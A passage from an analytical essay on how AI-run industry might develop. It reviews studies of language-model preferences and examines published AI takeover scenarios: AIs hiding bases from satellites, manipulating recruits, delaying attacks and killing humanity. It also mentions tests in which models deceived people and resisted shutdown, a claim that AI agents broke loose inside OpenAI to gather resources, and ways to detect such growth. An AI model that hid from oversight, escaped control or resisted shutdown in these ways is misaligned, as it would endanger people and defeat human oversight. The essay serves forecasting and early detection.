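where Φ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below the given value. If the means differ by 1 and the variances add up to 1, the model should choose x about 84% of the time. The better the scores predict a model's choices, the more coherent its preferences are.

Larger models had more coherent preferences. The largest ones preferred A to B, B to C and C to A in fewer than 1% of the sets of three options that Mazeika and colleagues checked. Larger models also had more similar preferences to one another, perhaps because they had learned from much the same text.

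Some of the models' preferences resembled human ones. Given a choice between $1,000 now and other sums up to five years later, GPT-4o discounted the future much as people do, steeply at first and then more gently. An AI that discounted this way might use up a star sooner than a perfectly patient one. GPT-4o also had preferences that its developers surely did not intend. Its choices implied that it valued one Japanese life about as much as ten American lives, and its own wellbeing more than that of a middle-class American. Models moderately preferred outcomes that gave an AI power without coercion, and larger models tended to reject power gained by force, which bears on whether an AI would seize resources.

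These are mostly stated preferences. Gu, Wang and Han, in *Alignment Revisited* (2025), distinguish the principles a model states in general terms from its revealed preferences, the choices it makes in concrete situations. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues, in *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026), point out that those situations were still hypothetical, and instead made each of 20 models carry out whichever task it chose.

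In one experiment by Wang and colleagues, models chose between a task and a version twice as long. They chose the shorter version more often for tedious work, such as sorting words, than for creative work of the same length, such as writing metaphors, and the difference was larger in more capable models. The models could be imitating people, who often complain about tedious work, but the study had no human participants or models from before assistant training for comparison. In another experiment, models favoured professional and technical tasks over real estate, with manufacturing near the middle. These were all kinds of office work, so the result gives little evidence about whether a model would seek land or factories.

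Wang and colleagues came closest to testing what models would build if left to choose, by giving them "free time" with a computer and web access. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro tended to draw mathematical patterns, while GPT-5.4 read astronomy news. These are familiar human hobbies, but each session lasted at most ten turns and the models had nothing physical to build with.

### Why stated choices are weak evidence

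If a model wanted the outcomes it chose, it should work harder to bring them about. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested this with seven models. They first measured each model's preferences using the method of Mazeika and colleagues, and the resulting scores correctly predicted 94.4% of the choices set aside for checking. They then asked each model to write competition entries, which were essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical failures and translations. If an entry won, a sponsor would fund an outcome that the model had ranked high or low. A panel of other AI models compared the entries without knowing which outcome was at stake. The table shows how often the first version in each row won, excluding ties.

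| Versions compared | First version won |
|---|---|
| High-ranked or low-ranked outcome | 51.2% |
| With or without an appeal for greater effort | 76.8% |
| "World-class" or "skilled" writer | 61.2% |
| Harmful cause or no cause | 40.5% |

Prizes that would fund the models' favourite outcomes made no detectable difference to the quality of their work. The models could have done better, since a plain appeal for effort improved their work. They may have doubted the sponsor, but they did not simply ignore what the prize would pay for, because their work got worse when the money would go to harmful causes.

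Other experiments show how much a model's choice can depend on the way someone asks. *Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models* (2026) gave 82 models a voting problem in two logically equivalent versions. The models chose a given option 4.3% of the time in one version and 68.8% in the other. In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026), Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues told a model to play an evil character, and its preferences became slightly opposed to those of the default assistant. They could also move the model's chance of choosing a particular task from about 1% to 99% by directly changing its internal activity. What such a model would build could therefore depend more on who was running it than on any lasting preference of its own.

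Models' answers about their own behaviour are also unreliable. In *Strangers to Themselves* (2026), asking a model what it would do had almost no predictive value, and models understated how often they would behave harmfully. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) used models' answers to predict their moves in the last round of various games, where planning ahead no longer matters. The predictions were still inaccurate, most consistently about how much money a model ended up with. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) concludes that the gap between moral judgement and behaviour widens sharply when models act on their own.

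An AI's stated choices are least reliable when it acts on its own for a long time, as it would have to when building anything large. A better test would give an AI a budget, materials and years of simulated time, and observe what it builds without being asked for anything in particular.

### Inherited infrastructure

Whatever their aims, early machines will have to work with human roads, voltages and factories. Some features of this infrastructure will outlast the reasons for them, as the standard railway gauge has. More than half of the world's railways have rails 1,435 millimetres apart, a width that George Stephenson took from horse-drawn coal wagonways in the north of England. The width kept spreading after locomotives replaced horses because new lines had to connect with existing ones.

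Cargo loads, unlike the width of railway track, changed when machines replaced people, because their size had depended on what dockers could handle and not on matching what was already built. Until the 1950s, ships carried much of their freight in sacks, crates and barrels. Once cranes did the lifting, steel containers that weigh up to 30 tonnes when full took over most of this trade within a few decades. Programming has changed in a similar way, as Binder notes, since AI agents that write code don't type on keyboards.

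Features that suit only human users, such as staircases and the humanoid robots that climb them, should disappear fairly quickly from new plants. If the economy doubled every year, equipment from before the boom would make up at most about 3% of the total after five years. Features that let machines connect with one another could last much longer, because new equipment has to work with the old.

How long old standards last depends on how much they waste. Suppose an old standard adds 10% to the cost of new equipment, and converting all existing equipment would cost 10% of its value. In an economy that doesn't grow and replaces 4% of its equipment a year, converting would save 0.4% of that value annually. At 5% interest, all the future savings are worth only 8% today, so nobody would convert. In an economy that doubles every year, the savings are worth about 7% of the existing equipment's value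 for each year of growth, after allowing for what the resources could have earned elsewhere, so converting pays for itself in under 18 months. If the standard added only 1% to the cost of new equipment, converting would take about 14 years to pay for itself, so the standard could last through the whole boom.

Converting is also easier when owners act together. In 1886, railway companies in the American South moved one rail three inches inwards along more than 11,000 miles of track in about two days. A single AI in charge of all industry could organize changes like this. Machines on the Moon would have no existing network to match.

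In *Why did you write the ending in the way that you did?*, Yudkowsky and Soares say they expect a superintelligence to push its technology close to the limits of physics. That would eliminate designs inherited from humans that wasted much energy or material. But a machine economy might keep our screw threads forever, because switching to equally good ones would bring it no closer to those limits.

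### The assumption that AI must be alien

It is also a mistake to correct for human-centred thinking by assuming that everything about AI must be strange. Carlsmith notes that people who worry about AI often cite odd behaviour, such as that of Sydney, the erratic early version of Microsoft's Bing chatbot, as evidence that AI is hard to control. If they count such cases, they should also count the many in which a model behaves well in a new situation. Models have deceived people and resisted shutdown in tests, but Carlsmith observes that they mostly did so for reasons people can understand, such as finishing a task.

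On the other side, Carlsmith finds some transcripts of models' reasoning creepy enough to suggest a "strange, alien mind", and thinks it plausible that more powerful systems will be at least as strange. But an AI that reasons strangely may still behave in ordinary ways, and it could build ordinary structures even if its aims were strange. NASA's evolved antenna looks like nothing an engineer would draw, yet it sent ordinary radio signals to ordinary ground stations. An AI whose aims nobody understood would still need foundations strong enough to support its factories. A forecaster who leaves streets out of a machine city has to explain how materials would move through it.

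## What takeover scenarios have AI build

Some of the most vivid descriptions of machine cities come from takeover scenarios, narrative forecasts in which AI systems gain control of the world against human wishes. Their authors usually care more about how the AI wins than about what it builds, so the construction may take up only a few paragraphs. It can still matter a great deal to the plot, because in some scenarios people die because they are in the way of the building work.

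### Factories in special zones

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known scenario of this kind. In its "race" ending, an AI called Agent-5 gains the American government's trust, and in 2028 the United States and China both create special economic zones to build weapons faster. The governments waive most regulations there, and AI plans the work. People who have lost their jobs move in for the high pay, and Agent-5 uses phones and augmented-reality glasses to tell them how to build the factories. Some factories make consumer goods or weapons, but most of the new capacity is used to build more factories. By the end of the year, the factories produce a million robots a month.

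The human features of this stage make sense, because the AI needs hands and has to start with existing plants. Kokotajlo and colleagues compare the change to car factories switching to planes and tanks in the Second World War. A million robots a month is a high figure if the robots are humanoids. Epoch AI thought 5 to 10 million humanoids a year might be plausible by the end of 2030, and a million a month would be 12 million a year, two years earlier. But the scenario refers to "a variety of robots", which could include simpler machines, and manufacturers already made about 16 million drones in 2025.

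Kokotajlo and colleagues think the zones could double their output in about a year on their own, partly because a modern car factory produces its own weight in cars in less time than that. This is weak evidence, because the factory buys most of that weight as finished parts and does not build more car factories. Trade makes the zones grow faster still. *AI 2027* says in a footnote that this effect is largest early on, when the robots can buy what they lack and break up old equipment for parts.

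In 2029 a joint successor, Consensus-1, replaces the American and Chinese AIs and has no rival. By early 2030 its factories have filled the zones and large parts of the ocean, and it gets permission to expand into areas where people live. For about three months it covers prairies and ice caps with factories and solar panels. Then it decides that the remaining people are too much of an obstacle and kills them. By 2035 its machines have put trillions of tonnes of planetary material into orbit around the Sun, and data centres, laboratories and particle colliders cover the Earth. Human-like creatures sit in offices, reading about the work and approving of it.

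The choice of sites looks more human-centred than the expansion does. Prairies are flat and fairly sunny, but ice caps are of little use to a machine and seem suitable mainly because nobody lives there. The ending never mentions deserts, though perhaps the zones had already filled them.

The creatures in offices are easier to justify. Training rewarded an earlier AI, Agent-4, for research that looked impressive, so it could plausibly have come to want an impressed audience. The same training explains the laboratories, but not why the colliders are on Earth, since a collider needs a very good vacuum and space already has one.

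### Boiled oceans and star-sized minds

Chapter 9 of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* describes much larger projects. In the online supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares list the speculative technologies behind the chapter, including artificial ribosomes (ribosomes make proteins in cells), machines that pull hydrogen out of stars and fuse it, computers powered by a whole star, and oceans boiled as coolant. They call the chapter their best guess about how technology would look close to the physical limits.

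This list avoids most of the human details in other scenarios, such as driver's seats and staircases. But physics sets several limits, and a builder can't approach all of them at once. Boiling the oceans would take about 3.6 × 10²⁷ joules. The Sun emits that much energy in about ten seconds, but the Earth would need more than 900 years to absorb it from sunlight. Boiling the oceans in a decade would mean releasing heat about a hundred times as fast as the Earth absorbs sunlight. Without water to take up that heat, the ground would have to reach more than 600 °C to radiate it away.

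Boiling the oceans therefore makes sense for a builder that is in a great hurry and wants to work on Earth rather than in space. Fusing a star's hydrogen suits a patient builder, because lifting the gas out of the star is so slow. One AI might do both at different times, but physics doesn't determine how impatient it would be. Yudkowsky and Soares say it doesn't matter how close to the limits a superintelligence gets, since the damage would very probably extend beyond one planet anyway. That is a fair point about the stakes, but a forecaster who wants to know what the machines would build still has to assume something about their patience.

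### Rebuilding with survivors

In Clymer's *How AI Takeover Might Happen in Two Years*, an AI called U3 destroys most of humanity before U3 has an industry of its own. Clymer set the attack in June 2026, which has now passed. U3 prepares bases on every major continent and hides them from satellites under large canopies. The bases contain batteries, AI hardware, excavators, concrete mixers and manufacturing machines. Human recruits set up production lines for radios, cameras, vaccines and protective suits.

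Most of this equipment passes the substitution test because U3 could buy it. An AI-designed excavator might be better than an ordinary one, but somebody would have to build it first. The nuclear power plants that U3 is building by 2029 are harder to explain. Binder rejects nuclear power for very fast growth because the plants are large and slow to build, and Clymer gives no reason for U3 to prefer them to solar panels.

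Clymer's schedule also requires the number of robots to grow quickly. People outnumber robots a million to one in August 2026, which implies about 8,000 robots. By January 2027 only 3% of humanity is alive, or about 240 million people. If 100 million of them work, the number of robots must grow 12,500-fold to overtake them in 2031. That takes nearly 14 doublings, or one about every four months. Binder's fastest estimate for existing technology is similar, but it assumes an intact economy.

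One reader of Clymer objects that 3% of humanity, or 240 million people, could not keep all the necessary industry running. The main difficulty is who survives rather than how many, since Cotra guesses that tens of millions of people sustain today's AI systems. If survival were random, about thirty of the specialists who make Carl Zeiss's optics for chip-printing machines would be left, going by Patel's guess. U3 could have protected the specialists in advance, but in the story it chooses criminal groups and cult leaders because they are easy to manipulate.

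U3 keeps its remaining humans in glass domes, with gardens and robot servants, because it has enough morality left to accept the small sacrifice. The domes' human-centred design makes sense because they exist to keep humans alive. They also protect people from quickly rising temperatures, which would be consistent with a fast-growing industry that releases a lot of heat.

### Growth under a treaty

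The most prominent new scenario of 2026, the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, describes how governments could avoid a takeover. Kokotajlo's team calls it a recommendation, not a prediction. In it, the United States and China delay superintelligence, which would have arrived in 2030, until 2040. Scott Alexander, who contributed to both scenarios, writes in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that the two countries restrict AI-run growth to special economic zones that all parties monitor. These zones make it possible to regulate AI, unlike the ones in the race ending, which exist to free it from regulation.

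The treaty also responds to the rivalry that Binder expects to force owners to reinvest. Alexander calculates that if the American economy grew by 150% a year and the Chinese one by 100%, America's would be nine times the size of China's after ten years, and the United States could easily crush its rival. If both countries accept limits and can check each other's zones, neither has to grow as fast as possible to be safe. The economy still grows at double-digit and even triple-digit rates.

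Alexander jokes that the zones would keep the 200-storey nano-assembly plant out of people's backyards. People build towers where many of them want to be in the same place. That reason doesn't apply to tiny machines, though a treaty that limited the size of each zone might be a reason to build upwards.

The scenario's dollar figures also make it hard to infer how many houses or hospitals the machines would be building. Every citizen receives a dividend that rises from $25,000 a year in 2033 to $1.6 million in 2035. This is a 64-fold increase, but even an economy that grew by 150% a year would become only about six times as large in those two years. The dividend follows the production of computing power, and Astral Codex Ten gives it in dollars adjusted for extreme deflation.

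### The scenarios compared

This table shows how each of the five kinds of human-centred assumption appears in the scenarios. Many of the entries have a good justification.

| Kind of assumption | *AI 2027*, race ending | *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* | Clymer | *AI 2040* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Needs | Consumer goods until 2030 | None in the listed technologies | Vaccines, crops and domes | A dividend for every citizen |
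| Bodily form | Workers with glasses, later creatures in offices | None | Human hands, ordinary excavators | A plant measured in storeys |
| Motives | Research and influence, learned in training | Open | Fear of rival AIs, slight kindness | Aims that people choose |
| Timescale and size | Car factories, wartime conversion | Physical limits, with some haste | Nuclear plants by 2029 | A pace that governments agree |
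| Units | Robots per month, the Dow Jones index | Planets and stars | Robots compared with workers | GDP, adjusted dollars |

The book has the fewest human features, but that doesn't make it the most accurate, because it describes a later period, when the machines have had time to replace what they inherited. In the first few years, an AI would have to use human workers and equipment, so a scenario without them would leave out how the AI got started. The weaker assumptions are those kept after the reason for them has gone, such as putting solar panels on ice caps when the builder could choose any site on Earth.

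In *AI 2027*, Consensus-1 departs from human habits by waiting unusually long before it turns on people. It doesn't mind the delay, and gaining more power makes success more certain. A human conspirator would worry about growing old or being betrayed.

### Materials and haulage

In *Why AI Won’t Kill Us by 2030, and Probably Ever* (November 2026), the physicist and science-fiction writer Shahin Kaveh criticizes this whole kind of forecast. Kaveh complains that the scenarios spend tens of thousands of words on how a superintelligence could end up with the wrong goals, then cover extinction in two or three vague paragraphs. In chess, one can be sure that the better player will win without knowing which moves will do it. Kaveh thinks forecasters wrongly apply this reasoning to the physical world, where hauling enough material for a machine civilization takes a long time, however clever the planner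 is. A worldwide operation is also very hard to prepare in secret.

Kaveh's main example is the race ending, and the complaint about proportion is fair. Commentators also pay little attention to the construction. For example, *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?* (Wennerberg, 2026) quotes the attack at length but starts the quotation just after the passage about factories and solar panels.

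But *AI 2027* partly answers Kaveh in a separate note on how fast a robot economy could double. The AI converts existing factories rather than duplicating the world's supply chains overnight. Those factories make mining equipment and solar panels in advance, for when the human economy can no longer supply enough. The AI doesn't have to hide the factories, because governments approve them and Wall Street invests trillions of dollars. Kaveh's point about secrecy is a better objection to Clymer's hidden bases, which need someone to deliver cement for their concrete mixers.

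Based on Binder's material estimates, a minimal solar power system as large as today's world power supply would contain roughly 500 million tonnes of iron, 70 million tonnes of carbon and 16 million tonnes of copper. Even if all of this material, less than 600 million tonnes in total, crossed an ocean, it would equal only about 5% of the roughly 12 billion tonnes of cargo that ships carry each year. Mining is more work because each tonne of copper requires moving about 200 tonnes of rock, but copper mines already move more rock each year than this system would require.

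The comparison leaves out robots and factories. The problem also gets much worse as the system grows. Covering all land with panels would take about 5.3 billion tonnes of copper, more than three times the known resources, so the builders would have to switch to other metals or find far more ore. Kaveh's objection is therefore weak against the first few doublings but stronger against the last ones.

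### Covering the land with solar panels

Binder puts world power use at 18 terawatts (TW) and estimates that panels of the minimal design could supply 6 petawatts, or 6,000 TW, if they covered all the land on Earth. The number of doublings, n, that it takes to get from one to the other is given by

18 × 2ⁿ = 6,000

so n is about 8.4. At one doubling a year, this takes over eight years. At Binder's central estimate for existing technology, a doubling every four to eight months, it takes roughly three to five and a half years. If the power supply doubled every 16 days, the limit Binder calculates for the minimal design, it would take about four and a half months.

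| Doublings | Power | Share of land | Doubling every year | Doubling every 16 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 18 TW | 0.3% | 0 years | 0 days |
| 3 | 144 TW | 2.4% | 3 years | 48 days |
| 6 | 1,150 TW | 19% | 6 years | 96 days |
| 7 | 2,300 TW | 38% | 7 years | 112 days |
| 8 | 4,600 TW | 77% | 8 years | 128 days |
| 8.4 | 6,000 TW | 100% | 8.4 years | 134 days |

The last column is still a limit rather than a forecast, because robots, vehicles and chips would have to grow as fast as the panels. It starts with 18 TW of a system nobody has built, whereas a real economy would have to make the first panels using power from today's plants. Robots would also have to lay half of all the panels in the last 16 days, covering more than the area of the European Union every day.

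The race ending allows a similar check. Kokotajlo and colleagues say that their story speeds up economic growth by about 1.5 orders of magnitude, or 32-fold. If the world economy now doubles every 20 years, it would then double about every seven and a half months. If the robot economy already used 18 TW in mid-2028, which is a very generous assumption, it would use about 160 TW by mid-2030. Supplying that much power would take some 4 million square kilometres of solar panels. The ice caps of Greenland and Antarctica alone cover about 16 million square kilometres.

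At that rate the machines would need another 15 months to cover the ice caps, and more than four additional years if they had started with 1% of the assumed power. Because growth is exponential, such errors change the date fairly little. Misjudging the land area by a factor of four shifts the date by no more than two doubling times.

Where the machines built would determine when they started to compete with people for land. About a third of the world's land is farmland, including pasture, so factories on the prairies would displace farms almost immediately. Deserts outside the polar regions cover roughly another fifth. If the machines filled those first, they could go through about six doublings before they needed much other land. At one doubling a year, their expansion would seem harmless for about six years, and they would then cover all the remaining land in less than two and a half years.

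### Whether deaths depend on construction

*AI 2027* connects its reason for human deaths closely to its building plan, since Consensus-1 kills people because they obstruct the expansion. But sparing them would cost surprisingly little growth. If the machines left all farmland alone and used the other two-thirds, they would lose only about 0.6 of a doubling, or seven months at one doubling a year. A very impatient AI might refuse to wait that long. One that was willing to wait years before it turned on people would have less reason to refuse. (People would still have to cope with the machines' heat and pollution.)

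Land on the Earth would also soon matter less. Armstrong and Sandberg's figures imply that a trillion tonnes of collectors near Mercury could deliver about 750 petawatts, 125 times as much as panels covering all the Earth's land. The race ending has trillions of tonnes in orbit by 2035. Kokotajlo and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that an AI that considered the Earth special could preserve it and take material from Mercury and the asteroids instead.

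This removes one motive for killing people but leaves another. Agent-4 designs Agent-5 to make the world safe for Agent-4, which includes eliminating potential threats, and Consensus-1 inherits that purpose. People who might build a rival AI would be a threat even if the machines needed none of their land, so rejecting the scenario's map does not refute its ending.

In Clymer, U3 attacks before it builds because it fears that rival AIs will get ahead, so the deaths do not depend on its construction plan. Its need for workers is a reason not to attack, because the attack leaves it with untrained survivors for more than four years. The book's chapter falls between these cases. A superintelligence that used the oceans as coolant would kill everyone on Earth whether or not it saw them as a threat, but only a builder in a hurry would need to use the oceans that way.

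In *My response to AI 2027*, Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin (2025) accepts the scenario's fast construction for the sake of argument. He objects that the leading AI gains godlike powers while everybody else's defences stay roughly where they are. If the strongest AI could turn fields and forests into factories by 2030, he argues, the second-strongest could surely put sensors and air filters in people's buildings. Better manufacturing would also let towns make more of this equipment locally, without global supply chains.

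A high chance that an attack would partly fail might deter an AI that already had a lot to lose, as in the earlier calculation of how much risk is worth taking. Buterin doesn't claim that people would win. The argument requires defences that the leading AI does not control and cannot simply hack. The race ending has no such defences, because Consensus-1 has replaced its only serious rival and captured governments and the media. Buterin's criticism is therefore strongest against the assumption that one AI would end up controlling everything, and it gives people a reason to prevent that well before the factories spread.

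### How long AI would need people

The scenarios also differ in how long AI would depend on human workers. In *AI 2027*, people build the first factories in 2028, and by late 2029 only a few niche industries still trade with the robots, for example by collecting old equipment for scrap. U3 needs its human allies until 2031. If artificial ribosomes could make molecular machines, as the book supposes, an AI might need people only until the first laboratory experiments worked.

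In Clymer's scenario, U3 stops depending on people when robots outnumber human labourers. That is a poor test, because a billion robots could still depend on thirty lens makers. A better test is whether the robots can do every job the machine economy needs, including rare repairs. Lee expects machines to leave people with 1 to 5% of the work in many jobs. If he is right, a superintelligence that killed everyone in 2030 would soon lose its chip plants, and one that understood this would probably wait.

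A longer period of dependence gives people more time to notice a problem and refuse to cooperate. But it wouldn't protect everyone, because the machines might need only tens of millions of workers. Those workers also might not know they had leverage. In the race ending, they come willingly because the pay is good, and each does a small part of a project that only the AI understands.

### Warning signs

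People trying to detect an industrial explosion early might count robots, look for new construction in satellite images, or track orders for power equipment. These signs would work well for the first stage of the race ending, with its crowded zones and million robots a month, but less well for machines that didn't resemble human industry.

Robot counts depend on what people recognize as a robot. Counts of humanoids get a lot of attention, but an AI could expand production with fixed arms, wheeled machines and drones. Satellite surveys could miss factories on the seabed or under canopies like U3's. Orders for grid connections would not reveal a site that made its own solar panels and batteries.

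In their note on doubling times, Kokotajlo and colleagues describe an industry that might show none of the three signs. An AI might design algae that animals can't digest and release them into the sea, where they would double twice a day. Other engineered organisms would eat the algae and turn them into products for floating factories, which could build rockets. *AI 2027* suggests that such algae could cover the oceans in two months.

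A survey that measures area gives very little warning of growth this fast. One week before the algae covered the oceans' 360 million square kilometres, they would have 14 doublings left and cover only about 22,000 square kilometres, slightly more than the area of Wales. Two weeks before, they would cover just over one square kilometre. In practice they would probably spread more slowly, because a patch grows outwards only from its edge unless currents or ships carry pieces elsewhere, and natural algae run short of nutrients. Still, a surveyor would do better to measure an unfamiliar patch's growth rate than to wait until it is large.

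Some early signs might not involve land. Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026) write in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* that groups of AI agents that had broken loose within OpenAI worked together in the summer of 2026 to obtain resources and internet access. A survey of construction sites would not have detected this. An AI that bought its factories through ordinary companies, as U3 does with its laboratories, could also look like a normal customer for some time.

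Signs based on physics would depend less on what the machines looked like. Industry has to release the energy it uses as heat, so satellites could be used to look for heat sources that don't match any known industrial plant. Growth also takes materials. Binder's minimal solar panels contain iodine, and building enough of them to match today's world power supply would take about 1.6 million tonnes of it, roughly fifty years of current production. A sudden iodine shortage would strongly suggest that somebody was building those panels, but monitoring iodine would not detect an AI that had chosen a different design.
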